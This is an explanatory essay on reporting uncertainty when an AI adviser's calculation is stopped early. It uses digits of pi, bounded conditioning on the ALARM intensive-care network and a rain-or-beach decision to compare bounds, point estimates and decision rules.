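# Should AI advisers report the range left by unfinished computation, or a single number?

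## What a stopped calculation can and cannot tell you

An adviser that calculates its answers often has to give one before the calculation is finished. A diagnostic program may need hours to check every disease it covers against every symptom, when the doctor wants a figure within a minute. A program that plans deliveries may still be comparing routes when the vans have to leave. If the adviser stops early, it may have established only that the figure it was computing, such as a probability or a cost, lies between two limits. It can report those limits, a single figure, or both. This choice raises a philosophical question that is older than AI advisers, and the simplest example of it involves a digit of pi.

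Suppose a user asks an AI adviser whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even, and nobody in the conversation has worked it out. The definition of pi fixes the digit, so chance plays no part, and an ordinary computer can find it in under a second. But the adviser doesn't yet know the answer, and if it must say how likely "even" is, one half seems about right. That number is a credence, a degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1.

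For digits of pi further out, the doubt is practically permanent. According to Eurasia Review's *Pi*, the companies Backblaze and StorageReview released a calculation of 314 trillion digits in March 2026. *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (2017) uses the example of the digit in place 10^100, a one followed by a hundred zeros, which no computer will reach by the same method.

### Two kinds of not knowing

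More calculation from the same information would remove computational uncertainty, whereas only new information about the world would remove evidential uncertainty. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difference with a computer whose program we know but whose output we don't. The program might compute whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd or even, which we could work out ourselves, or its output might depend on a coin toss we didn't see, whose result we couldn't work out however long we thought.

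Most practical questions involve both unfinished calculation and unknown facts about the world. Suppose a user wins a prize only if an unseen coin landed heads and a digit the adviser has not yet calculated is even. If the adviser gives each a probability of one half, the chance of winning is 0.25. Once the adviser finishes the calculation, the chance drops to 0 if the digit is odd, or rises to 0.5 if it is even and stays there until somebody looks at the coin. A finished calculation can therefore still leave a probability well short of certainty, as it will in nearly every medical or weather question.

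This pair of terms does not correspond to the pair that machine-learning researchers use most, "aleatoric" and "epistemic" uncertainty. They commonly define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove, and aleatoric uncertainty as the part that would remain. An uncomputed digit fits neither definition, since no data set will supply it and it is not random. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) finds the common definition faulty even for ordinary data. Its example is an unknown quantity about which the training data carry no information, however large the sample, but which a single observation from outside the usual range would reveal exactly. The paper argues that whether an uncertainty is "reducible" depends on what one is allowed to acquire. Computing time is another thing one can acquire, so an adviser that calls its uncertainty reducible should say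 whether it would take more time or more data to reduce it. People who run large simulations already make this distinction. *Machine Learning* (2025), a survey that draws on particle physics, notes that they have separate names for numerical error and for the gaps left by a shortage of computing resources.

### Savage's difficulty and Good's answer

Standard probability theory does not allow a credence of one half in a claim of arithmetic. One of its rules is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit is a 7. Any statement implies every mathematical truth, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies "the digit is a 7". As Garrabrant and colleagues point out, anyone who follows the rule must then be as sure of the 7 as of 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is not a 7, the same reasoning makes "the digit is not a 7" certain, so the credence in 7 must be 0. The theory permits no credence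 in between, even for someone who has not done the calculation.

The statistician Leonard Savage, one of the founders of the modern theory of personal probability, described a problem with the theory that the philosopher Ian Hacking reports in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967). To comply with the theory, someone who has to risk money on a remote digit of pi would have to compute the digit first, even if the computing costs more than the bet could pay, which is plainly bad advice. Hacking was among those who proposed loosening the rule, so that the fact that A implies B constrains a person's probabilities only once that person has established it. Garrabrant and colleagues observe that the loosened rule does not settle which probabilities to use in the meantime.

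I. J. Good, a statistician who had recognised the problem by 1950, gave a number. In *Dynamic Probability, Computer Chess, and the Measurement of Knowledge* (1977), he allowed a probability of 0.1 that a remote digit of pi is a 7. He called such a probability "dynamic", meaning that it can change through thought alone, without any new event or observation. When the calculation ends, the 0.1 becomes 0 or 1. Until then, a person can use it like any other probability, to set odds or compare two courses of action.

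No theorem supplies the 0.1. Mathematicians suspect, but have not proved, that pi is normal in base ten, meaning that all blocks of digits of the same length appear equally often in the long run. Michael Kleber reported in April 2026 that every possible sequence of thirteen digits occurs within about the first 294.4 trillion places, but this proves nothing about later digits. Garrabrant and colleagues justify the figure by a more modest principle, that a reasoner with nothing else to go on should believe a claim to the degree that similar claims have proved true. We would distrust someone who was nearly sure, for no reason, that some far-off digit was a 9.

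The principle also makes the probability testable, but only over many digits. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the stated things turn out true. If an adviser gives 0.1 to "this digit is a 7" for ten thousand digits, it should find about a thousand 7s once it has computed them all. If it finds three thousand, 0.1 was a poor estimate, even though each digit was fixed all along.

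*Logical Induction* goes further by giving an algorithm that produces such numbers for every statement in a formal mathematical language. Garrabrant and colleagues treat each statement as a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and they read the share's price as the reasoner's credence. They require that no trader who uses a reasonably fast strategy and risks only a limited amount can make unlimited profit from these prices. From this they prove that if late digits of pi are hard to predict, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" settles near 10 cents. This result answers the worry that a credence in an unfinished calculation must be incoherent. The algorithm is not a tool for advisers, however, because its guarantees hold only in the long run and its inventors describe it as impractical.

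### Limits and estimates

The statement "the digit is even" therefore has guaranteed bounds of 0 and 1 and a best estimate of 0.5. Guaranteed bounds are a lower and an upper limit that provably contain the result of the finished calculation, given the model. The width is the upper limit minus the lower limit, here 1, the largest possible for a probability. The best estimate is the single figure the adviser would use if it had to act now. It is compatible with the bounds because they describe what the finished calculation might yield, while the estimate is for deciding what to do before then.

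The condition "given the model" matters more in medicine than in arithmetic. If a diagnostic program uses the wrong disease rates, its bounds will still contain the figure it would reach if it finished, but that figure will be wrong about the patient.

Even with a perfect model, bounds can leave out useful information. *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* includes a variant in which we learn only that the remote digit is odd. The natural credence in 7 rises from 0.1 to 0.2, because five candidates remain instead of ten, but the guaranteed bounds on "the digit is a 7" stay at 0 and 1. An adviser that reported only bounds would give the same report before and after a discovery that doubled the probability. Bounds also don't show which values in the range are possible. The finished answer to "is the digit even?" will be exactly 0 or exactly 1, so a user who hears "between 0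 and 1" and thinks it could be 0.6 has misunderstood.

What an adviser can report when it stops depends on the kind of procedure it was running. An anytime algorithm can return an answer whenever it is stopped, and its answers get better the longer it runs. Dean and Boddy coined the name in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning* (1988). Their example is a robot beside a conveyor belt that must recognise each object before it reaches the end. The objects arrive at irregular intervals, so the robot sometimes has plenty of time to study an image and sometimes almost none. It therefore needs an anytime algorithm that it can suspend and resume with little overhead, and whose answers improve in a well-behaved way. Dean and Boddy contrast this with "one-shot" procedures, which give nothing useful until a fixed time has passed and then give their full answer.

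Computing a remote digit of pi is close to one-shot. An adviser that stops just before the end has learned a great deal about earlier digits but nothing about whether this one is even, so its bounds are still 0 and 1. Other calculations tighten their bounds gradually, as the diagnostic network in the next section does. But an anytime algorithm doesn't have to produce bounds. Dean and Boddy's definition concerns how useful the current answer is, so a procedure can meet it by returning a steadily better route or diagnosis without proving how far that answer falls short of the best one.

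It is often right to stop a calculation early. *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (Zilberstein 1996) describes the field's typical problems as ones where computing the best answer is either infeasible or not worth the effort. Savage had made the second point in his complaint about the digit of pi, and by 1996 engineers had turned it into a design principle.

### A bet on the twentieth digit

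A small bet shows how the difference between bounds and an estimate can affect a decision. In an online exchange about how to act when one has very little idea of the consequences, one participant imagined an action that loses $1 if the 20th digit of pi is odd and gains $2 if it is even. The participant said that without looking up the digit, the range of credences is 0 to 1, but the bet is still a good one.

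Write p for the probability that the digit is even. The expected gain in dollars is

2p − 1(1 − p) = 3p − 1.

The bet's expected value is $0.50 at p = 0.5, −$1 at the lower bound and +$2 at the upper bound. If an adviser reports only the bounds, the user learns that the bet might lose $1 or win $2, which was already clear from the terms. Reporting 0.5 gives the user a fairly robust reason to accept, since the estimate could fall to 1/3 before the expected value turned negative.

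The same arithmetic puts a price on finishing. A user who knew the digit first would accept only when it was even, and so would expect half of $2, or $1, where the user who bets blind expects $0.50. Computing the digit is worth up to 50 cents here and no more. (The 20th digit after the decimal point is a 6. Counting the leading 3 as the first digit makes the 20th a 4. The bet wins either way, which is no evidence that 0.5 was the right estimate, since a bettor who had said 0.9 would have won too.)

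The other participant objected that this does not address the case. Someone who guesses where their credence would end up after more thought, and then bets on that guess, already has a definite credence, whereas the example was supposed to be about indeterminate belief. If a person's belief really is spread over the whole range and favours no part of it, the bet has no single expected gain, so expected value gives them no reason to take it.

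The objection is logically sound. The first participant answered that a definite number may not be necessary, because a range is enough if every value in it leads to the same choice. For instance, with credences from 0.4 to 0.6, the expected gain runs from $0.20 to $0.80, so the user should accept at every value in the range. But 0.4 to 0.6 is a range of estimates, and the guaranteed bounds are still 0 and 1. The exchange had used "range of credences" for both. An adviser whose guaranteed bounds are 0 and 1 may still have a definite belief while its calculation is unfinished.

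The objector agreed that the plain pi case calls for no indeterminacy, because someone who knows nothing that favours odd or even can divide belief equally between them. The objector allowed that even this could still be resisted, because we have a rough physical picture of why a coin's two sides are alike, whereas with a digit of pi we merely know of no reason why odd and even should differ.

The objector made the case harder to show where a range would be appropriate. Sally has an unexplained gift for guessing whether remote digits are odd or even. She is right 70 per cent of the time on average, about 95 per cent when ecstatic, 50 per cent when her mood is neutral and only 10 per cent when very sad. All her past guesses were about digits beyond the millionth. Today she won a promotion and had an important flight cancelled, and she says that the 20th digit is odd. The objector thought that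 putting her chance of being right anywhere from 40 to 75 per cent was defensible, and that choosing one figure would be arbitrary. The chance of "even" is then between 0.25 and 0.60, and the expected gain from the bet is between −$0.25 and +$0.80. This time the range doesn't settle whether to bet, because it includes both losses and gains.

The first participant accepted the example and asked what would happen with more thought. A quick look might give 30 to 90 per cent, a careful hour 40 to 75, and a week something narrower. The person doing the thinking cannot tell whether unlimited thought would shrink the range to a single number or only narrow it. This is a strong reply for practical purposes, since the adviser has to stop somewhere in either case, but it doesn't settle the theoretical dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes one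 camp as holding that we lack exact credences only because we lack computing power and self-knowledge, and the other as holding that even a reasoner without those limits may lack exact credences, and perhaps should, when the evidence is poor. The camps have much less to disagree about when only calculation is missing, because both can accept that the finished calculation yields one figure.

### What a range may mean

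Someone who hears "between 0.40 and 0.75" cannot tell from the numbers alone what kind of range it is. If the range gives guaranteed bounds, the result of the finished calculation must fall within it, given the model. Statistical error bars are computed from a sample by a method that captures the true value at a stated rate, say 95 times in 100, so some of them will miss it. A speaker may also give a range merely to express vagueness, as with Sally's guess, because they cannot honestly choose a single figure. The ends of such a range are rough, and no proof or error rate supports them.

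Philosophers who take seriously beliefs that are not one exact number often represent them by a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the set to a committee in which each member holds a precise opinion, and the lowest and highest opinions give a lower and an upper probability. It also warns against confusing vagueness with lack of specificity. The claim that a coin's bias towards heads is "about 2/3" is vague but specific, while the claim that it definitely lies between 2/3 and 1 is not vague but leaves a wide range of values open.

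An exact range can also come from missing evidence. The economist Daniel Ellsberg described an urn of ninety marbles, of which thirty are red and the other sixty are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. The chance of drawing a blue one is between 0 and 2/3. These limits are as firm as those from a stopped calculation, but more computing would not narrow them, while counting the marbles would give the exact chance. A user who mistakes one kind of range for the other will wait for more computing when they should be gathering evidence, or the reverse.

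### Four possible reports

An adviser that stops early can report a single number, the bounds alone, a number with bounds, or a number with an expected shift. The expected shift is how far the adviser expects its best estimate to move after a stated amount of further work. The table applies these four kinds of report to three statements with the same best estimate, taking one second of ordinary computing as the further work.

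| Report | An unseen coin landed heads | The 87,653rd digit of pi is even | The 10^100th digit of pi is even |
|---|---|---|---|
| One number | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bounds only | 0.5 to 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Number with bounds | 0.5, within 0.5 to 0.5 | 0.5, within 0 to 1 | 0.5, within 0 to 1 |
| Number with expected shift | 0.5, shift of 0 | 0.5, shift of 0.5 | 0.5, shift of 0 |

The single number is enough for the $2 bet, but it doesn't show that a second of computation would settle one of the three questions. The bounds distinguish the coin, which leaves nothing to calculate, from the two digits, but they don't distinguish the digit a laptop can find from the one nobody will ever find. The expected shift distinguishes the two digits, but it is the same for the coin and the digit nobody will ever find.

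## A medical diagnosis network stopped partway

In some medical calculations, each step narrows the guaranteed bounds, and the program can calculate beforehand by how much. Horvitz, Suermondt and Cooper (1989) described such a method in *Bounded Conditioning* and tried it on a model of intensive-care medicine.

The model, which Ingo Beinlich designed and named ALARM, is a belief network with 37 nodes. Each node stands for something about the patient or the equipment, such as low blood volume or a kinked breathing tube. Arrows show which nodes affect which, and tables of probabilities give the strength of each effect. A doctor enters the monitor readings, and the program computes how probable everything else is, given those readings.

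A companion paper, *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989), describes the sort of question a doctor might put to the network. A 75-year-old woman in intensive care suddenly has trouble breathing. She may be in mild distress or in respiratory failure. If the doctors put her on a ventilator needlessly, weaning her off may take a long time, and she risks pneumonia in the meantime. If she is in failure and they wait, her heart may stop. The doctors want the probability of respiratory failure, but every minute of computing delays treatment.

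### Splitting the problem into weighted parts

Loops make the calculation slow. If no two nodes are connected by more than one path, the time grows in proportion to the size of the network. ALARM has many loops, and the worst-case time for networks like it grows exponentially.

Judea Pearl, a pioneer of belief networks, had found a way round the loops that he called conditioning. The program picks a few nodes, the "loop cutset", that between them interrupt every loop, and supposes a value for each. With a single true-or-false node it would solve the network once supposing "true" and once supposing "false". Each supposition leaves a simpler network without loops, which the program can solve quickly. It then averages the answers, weighting each by how probable its supposition is given the findings. If the weights are w₁ to wₙ and the answers q₁ to qₙ, the exact probability is

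w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + … + wₙqₙ.

The number of combinations can become a problem. Five true-or-false nodes give 32 subproblems, and each additional true-or-false node doubles the count. One five-node cutset for ALARM gave 108 subproblems because some of its nodes have more than two possible values.

Bounded conditioning is Pearl's method with provision for stopping. When a finding comes in, the program multiplies each subproblem's old weight by the probability of that finding under that supposition, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. It sorts the subproblems by weight and solves the heaviest first. Suppose it has solved j of them when time runs out. It doesn't know the remaining answers, but each is a probability and must lie between 0 and 1. If the program counts every unsolved answer as 0, it gets the lower limit:

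w₁q₁ + … + wⱼqⱼ.

If it counts every unsolved answer as 1, it gets the upper limit:

w₁q₁ + … + wⱼqⱼ + wⱼ₊₁ + … + wₙ.

The solved terms appear in both, so they cancel when we subtract, and the width is

wⱼ₊₁ + … + wₙ,

the total weight of the unsolved subproblems.

That expression does not contain any answer q. Solving a subproblem with weight w and answer q raises the lower limit by wq and reduces the upper limit by w(1 − q), so the range always narrows by w. The answer affects only how much of that narrowing comes from each end. Once the program has the weights, it can therefore list every future width before it solves anything.

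For the same reason, the width is identical for every node in the network, as Horvitz and colleagues point out. Suppose 30 per cent of the weight is unsolved and a doctor asks about a very rare complication, which has a probability of 0.001 in every subproblem solved so far. The bounds are 0.0007 and 0.3007. They are correct, but a doctor could easily read them as a warning that the complication is a real possibility, even though the calculation has produced no evidence for that.

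### How fast the range narrowed

With the 108-subproblem cutset, each subproblem took about 5 seconds, so a complete answer took about nine minutes. Horvitz and colleagues found that the width shrank roughly exponentially, quickly at first and then more slowly. *Reflection and Action* reports that in a typical run, on a computer with a 17-megahertz processor, the width halved in about 36 seconds and fell to about 0.25 after 72. In the paper's graph, each subproblem takes 12 seconds, so solving about three of them halved the width. Another cutset in that paper divided the same network into 144 subproblems, which would take nearly half an hour at 12 seconds each.

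Both papers describe these results as preliminary, and the results depend on the weights being very unequal. In the worst case all the subproblems weigh the same, and the width shrinks in proportion to the number solved. The 1989 paper illustrates this with an imaginary cutset of 15 true-or-false nodes, which makes 32,768 subproblems. With equal weights, the program must solve 16,384 of them to halve the width. If each node independently has a 0.75 chance of being true, the paper's formula gives 811, or about 2.5 per cent of the total. Removing the second half of the width takes the other 97.5 per cent of the work. An adviser that stopped after 811 subproblems would therefore have halved the width, whereas with equal weights it would have reduced it by only about 2.5 per cent.

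The simple formula for the width also needs exact weights. To update a weight, the program needs the probability of the new finding under that supposition, which it has only if it has finished processing the earlier findings. If a second finding arrives while the program is still working on the first, it has to put bounds on the weights as well. Horvitz and colleagues tried this with four findings in a row, each arriving after the program had solved 40 of the 108 subproblems for the one before. Horvitz (1990) reports in his doctoral thesis, *Computation and Action Under Bounded Resources*, that the narrowest width the program reached grew with each new finding.

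Bidyuk, Dechter and Rollon (2010), in *Active Tuples-based Scheme for Bounding Posterior Beliefs*, showed how bad this can get. They analysed the version in which the program knows only the old weights of the unsolved subproblems, and found that its bounds widen as the findings become less probable. Suppose the solved subproblems had 90 per cent of the old weight, give the findings a probability of 0.01, and all imply that the patient certainly has the disease. They contribute 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009. The unsolved ones had an old weight of 0.1, and for all the program knows the findings are certain under them, so they might contribute the whole 0.1. The lower limit is then

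0.009 / (0.009 + 0.1) ≈ 0.08,

although everything solved so far points to the disease. The caution has some sense to it, since a strange set of symptoms may well have a strange explanation that the program hasn't reached yet. But strange symptoms are also where a doctor would most want help. Bidyuk and colleagues offer a successor whose bounds are provably tighter.

Horvitz and Rutledge (1991) say in *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty* that several other algorithms, some of them exact, could already solve these networks in less time than bounded conditioning needed to finish. They kept using bounded conditioning because its range narrowed steadily and predictably, which made it good for studying when to stop, and they expected the lessons to matter most for larger networks. Faster processors have since made 108 such subproblems trivial to solve, but the number still multiplies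 with every node in the cutset, so a large enough network will take too long to solve on any computer.

### Three figures from one range

A single figure can conceal information, as this invented case shows. A doctor wants the probability of respiratory failure, and the program has had time to solve two of the five subproblems.

| Solved so far | Weight of the latest | Its answer | Lower limit | Upper limit | Width |
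|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| One | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| Two | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.3 |
| Three | 0.15 | not yet computed | ? | ? | 0.15 |
| Four | 0.1 | not yet computed | ? | ? | 0.05 |
| Five | 0.05 | not yet computed | ? | ? | 0 |

The solved part contributes 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.53, and the unsolved part could add anything from 0 to 0.3. If the doctor wants one number, the program has to assume a value for the unsolved part.

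It might use the probability of respiratory failure before any findings came in, say 0.2, for everything it hasn't solved, giving an estimate of 0.53 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.59. It might take the midpoint of the range, 0.68, which counts each unsolved answer as 0.5. Or it might assume that the unsolved subproblems would average out the same as the solved ones, giving 0.53 / 0.7, or about 0.76.

Now suppose the treatment threshold is 0.7, meaning that above this probability the doctors expect the patient to do better on the ventilator than off it. The estimates 0.59 and 0.68 are below the threshold and 0.76 is above it, although all three come from the same network, the same findings and the same 70 per cent of the calculation. A doctor who hears only "76 per cent" cannot know that the decision to ventilate depends on an assumption about the part of the calculation the program never did.

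*Reflection and Action* uses the midpoint. It argues that a program that has only the bounds on the final probability can reasonably treat every value between them as equally likely, and should use the mean of that distribution if it must act at once. The paper adds that detailed information about how the calculation converges could change the distribution, so the midpoint is a default for a program without such information.

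It often does have something better than the midpoint. For the rare complication above, with bounds of 0.0007 and 0.3007, the midpoint is 0.15. That is 150 times the probability found in every solved subproblem, and no sensible doctor would accept it. When a node has more than two values, the midpoints also add up to more than 1. Suppose the patient's breathing may be normal, mildly distressed or failing, and 0.3 of the weight is unsolved. The three lower limits add up to 0.7, and each midpoint is 0.15 above its lower limit, so the midpoints add up to 1.15 instead of 1.

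The other assumptions have faults too. Using 0.2 for the unsolved part ignores the effect of the findings, which produced an answer of 0.9 in the heaviest subproblem. Extrapolating from the solved part assumes that part is a fair sample, but the program chose those subproblems because they were the heaviest. There are also only two of them, and their answers, 0.9 and 0.4, are far apart.

Testing could help settle which rule to use. Researchers could run many calculations to the end and compare the final answers with what each rule would have estimated halfway through. *Reflection and Action* already proposed running simulated cases while the computer was idle, to learn how fast the bounds usually narrow, and the same runs could test the estimates. In one run shown in Horvitz's thesis, the midpoint after six of 108 subproblems was very close to the final probability. That's encouraging, but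 a single run can't show that the rule is good.

Until someone has done such a test, the program should show how it got its figure. For example, it could display "0.68, counting the unsolved 30 per cent as even odds, and certainly between 0.53 and 0.83 if the network is right". This is long for a bedside display, but each part gives the doctor different information.

### What the program can say about waiting

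Unlike most advisers that stop early, this one can predict a good deal about what more time would bring. In the invented case, if each subproblem takes 5 seconds, the program could report to the doctor that the range will shrink from 0.30 to 0.15 in 5 seconds and to 0.05 in 10, and that it will have the exact figure in 15.

The widths in that statement are exact, given the weights, but the times are estimates from past runs. If the program hasn't yet updated the weights, it can give only a typical rate of narrowing, such as "the range usually halves in about 36 seconds". Protos, the program that Horvitz built to decide when to stop calculating, first used such averages to check quickly whether to start a longer analysis.

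The program can't predict where in the current range the narrower one will lie, but it can limit the possibilities. The next subproblem has a weight of 0.15, so its answer can move the midpoint by at most 0.075 in either direction. To estimate the average size of that shift, the program must also assume how likely each answer is. If every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the average shift is about 0.04.

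That is a small movement, but it could easily change the recommendation because the midpoint is only 0.02 below the treatment threshold. Another 5 seconds of computation cannot prove that the probability is above 0.7, because the lower limit will rise only to 0.68 even if the next answer is 1. It could prove that the probability is below 0.7, but only if the next answer is under about 0.13. A doctor who can spare only 5 seconds should expect to decide with the threshold still inside the range, while one who can spare 15 seconds can have the network's exact answer.

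### A narrow range around a wrong answer

All these bounds hold only given the network, which may be wrong about the patient.

A small calculation shows how far off they can be. Suppose the network's tables put respiratory failure at 20 per cent of patients like this one, and suppose some finding turns up in 80 per cent of patients with respiratory failure and 10 per cent of those without. After the finding, the probability of failure is

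0.2 × 0.8 / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 0.67.

But suppose that on this ward only 5 per cent of such patients are in failure. The same calculation with that rate gives about 0.30. A program using the network's tables might report "0 to 1" at first, then "0.5 to 0.8", then "0.65 to 0.68". All three ranges are correct for the network, but only the first includes 0.30, the right figure for the patient. A doctor who takes a narrow range as a sign of a reliable diagnosis will therefore be misled more the longer the program runs.

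The width of the range depends on how the program divides up the calculation and how far it has got, not on how puzzling the patient is. Horvitz and colleagues ran two different cutsets on the same problem, with nothing about the patient changed, and got two different pairs of guaranteed bounds. The program could keep the higher of the two lower bounds and the lower of the two upper bounds, but in their trials the improvement didn't justify the extra computation.

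Representing doubt about the network's own numbers requires a different kind of range. In *Interval Influence Diagrams*, Fertig and Breese (1989) let the person who builds a network enter limits for a probability instead of an exact figure, and their method carries those limits through to the conclusions. In their example, one possible state of an unknown variable starts with a probability between 0.2 and 0.5. After an observation, the finished calculation puts it between 0.20 and 0.88. Some of that width may come from the method, because its limits can loosen with each step. But much of it comes from the imprecise inputs, and that part, like the range for Ellsberg's urn, will narrow only with new evidence.

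An adviser could easily have both rough figures in its tables and too little time to finish computing. It should report the uncertainty from each separately. A doctor given a single range of 0.4 to 0.9 needs to know whether another minute of computing would narrow it to 0.6 to 0.7 or leave it almost unchanged.

### Who was meant to see the bounds

Horvitz and colleagues describe using the medical program's guaranteed bounds to help work out how long to keep calculating before acting, which was the job of Protos in their project. Showing the bounds to doctors was not the main purpose, though they do mention a "system user" once as someone who might benefit from the computation.

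Protos estimates whether solving one more subproblem is worth the wait, using the current bounds, their expected width after that subproblem, and a table of how much harm each second of delay does. If not, it stops and recommends a treatment. A doctor using it as designed would receive the recommendation and might never see a probability or the bounds on it.

Protos had a screen that showed the bounds narrowing, with the midpoint and the treatment threshold drawn between them. Horvitz says he developed this display to validate and illustrate the program's decisions, and he describes an investigator calling it up. He also thought that future versions in real use "may need to justify their behaviors" to people, especially where the stakes were high. So he saw a case for showing users something similar, but to explain a recommendation the program had already made.

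This difference limits what the medical case can support. A control program uses a range of 0.53 to 0.83 as its designer intended, but a doctor might mistake the upper limit for a forecast or think the width describes the patient. The 1989 experiments measured how quickly the bounds narrowed and did not involve doctors reading them. They show that an adviser can produce a truthful range and a truthful account of what more time would do to it, but not whether a doctor would decide better with that information. Horvitz later studied a version of that question. His *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making* (1995) proposes ways to calculate the expected value of showing a piece of information to someone who must make a high-stakes decision quickly, so that a program can control how much it displays.

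## A decision about rain made before the calculation ends

Someone choosing between two actions often doesn't need an exact probability. Horvitz and colleagues designed their medical method to determine whether a probability was above or below a certain value, without waiting for the exact figure. Pittarelli (1994), in *Anytime Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities*, went further and argued that an adviser in this position is better off without a single figure. His main example is a trip to the beach.

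A person has to decide whether to go to the beach this afternoon, and it may rain. The table gives the utility of each outcome, a number for how good it would be for this person.

| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the beach | 0 | 1 |
| Stay at home | 0.8 | 0.2 |

If r is the probability of rain, going has an expected utility of 1 − r, and staying has an expected utility of

0.8r + 0.2(1 − r) = 0.2 + 0.6r.

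Going and staying are equally good when r = 0.5. The person does better to go if r is below this switch point and to stay if r is above it. The difference between the two options is 1.6 times the distance of r from 0.5.

### From 0 to 1 down to a settled choice

The adviser has seven premises about the weather, each with a probability range, and draws conclusions from them one at a time. It uses rules from Frisch and Haddawy's *Anytime Deduction for Probabilistic Logic* (1992). Before it applies any premise, its bounds on the probability of rain are 0 and 1.

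The calculation starts with a probability of at least 0.95 that the temperature will pass 85 degrees, and a probability between 0.4 and 0.6 that "if it passes 85, it will rain" is true. In this logic, an "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. The probability that the temperature doesn't pass 85 is at most 0.05, and the probability that the "if" statement is false is at most 0.6. Both premises are therefore true with a probability of at least 0.35, and when both are true, it rains. Rain also makes the "if" statement true, so the probability of rain can't exceed the statement's maximum of 0.6. The bounds on the probability of rain are now 0.35 and 0.6, with the switch point between them.

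The adviser then considers air pressure and humidity. Low pressure and high humidity each have a probability of at least 0.95, so they occur together with a probability of at least 0.9. The premise "if both occur, it will rain" has a probability between 0.65 and 0.95. By the same reasoning, the probability of rain has a lower limit of 0.9 + 0.65 − 1 = 0.55 and an upper limit of 0.95.

This whole range is above 0.5, so the person should stay at home, and Pittarelli's adviser stops calculating. The range is 0.40 wide, which is wider than the 0.25 range that did not settle the decision. The adviser did not use the two remaining premises, which concern rain in August.

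If the calculation had continued, it would have combined the two ranges into 0.55 to 0.6, but it could not have narrowed the result further because the premises are themselves ranges. The remaining 0.05 of width is evidential uncertainty, which only better weather data could remove.

These bounds are guaranteed only if the premises are consistent, a condition that *Correctness of Anytime Deduction for Probabilistic Logic* (1997) adds to Frisch and Haddawy's method. If the August premises had implied that the probability of rain was at most 0.3, they would have contradicted the lower limit of 0.55, but an adviser that stopped before reaching them wouldn't detect the conflict. The 1997 paper proposes checking the premises for consistency first, which uses some of the time saved by stopping early.

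### What the midpoint would have cost

Suppose the last train to the beach leaves when the bounds are 0.35 and 0.6. An adviser that uses the midpoint, 0.475, will recommend going, by a margin of 0.04. The next step of the calculation would have shown that the recommendation was wrong.

| Probability of rain | Going | Staying | Cost of the wrong choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.24, for staying |
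| 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.08, for going |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.16, for going |

The finished calculation puts the probability of rain between 0.55 and 0.6, so the expected utility of going is between 0.08 and 0.16 lower than that of staying. But when the train left, the adviser had not yet ruled out a probability of 0.35, at which staying would have been worse by 0.24. Given what the adviser had established by then, going was a reasonable gamble.

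One example does not show that midpoints do worse on average, and Pittarelli chose both its premises and their order. If the adviser had started with pressure and humidity, its midpoint would have been 0.75, and it would have recommended staying from then on.

### Keeping every option that could be best

Pittarelli uses a rule called E-admissibility, from the philosopher Isaac Levi, instead of an estimate. An action is E-admissible if it is the best available for at least one probability within the bounds. Going and staying are both E-admissible when the bounds are 0.35 and 0.6, but only staying is E-admissible when they are 0.55 and 0.95.

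As the bounds narrow, the list of actions can only shrink, so once an adviser has ruled out "go", further calculation from the same premises won't bring it back. If the adviser followed its best estimate instead, its advice could change and then change back, because the estimate can cross the switch point more than once.

With more than two options, the rule can discard one that a cautious person would like. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2007) gives an example with a coin whose chance of heads is between 0.28 and 0.70. Among the bets on offer are one that pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails, one that pays 4 on tails and nothing on heads, and one that pays 2.35 either way. The fixed payment has the best worst case, but at every possible chance of heads some other bet has a higher expected payment, so it isn't E-admissible. Troffaes defends the rejection.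 Someone who picks the first bet with a probability of 80 per cent and the second otherwise can expect 2.40 whichever way the coin lands. That is enough for a person who is content with a good average, but not for one who wants to be sure of 2.35.

### The dispute over maximum entropy

A well-known method for getting a single figure from a range comes from the physicist E. T. Jaynes. He held that someone with incomplete information should use the probability distribution with the greatest entropy the information allows, roughly the most evenly spread one. If the probability of rain is between 0.35 and 0.6, this method gives 0.5.

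The two options tie at 0.5, so a user who hears this figure will conclude that it doesn't matter whether they go, even though it may matter by as much as 0.24. One more step of calculation would show which option is better. *Interval-Based Decisions for Reasoning Systems* (Loui, Feldman and Kyburg, 1985) distinguishes equal expected utilities, which are supposed to leave a person indifferent, from a range, which often means that the person doesn't yet know enough to rank the options.

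Pittarelli accepts that maximum entropy always favours an E-admissible option, but objects that it discards the others, one of which may be best under the true probabilities. He also doubts that the figure it gives is usually close to the true probability. If A has a probability of 0.9 and B of 0.1, the probability of both is between 0 and 0.1. Maximum entropy treats A and B as independent and gives 0.09, well above the range's midpoint of 0.05. He concludes that computing any single figure for such a decision is "neither necessary nor wise".

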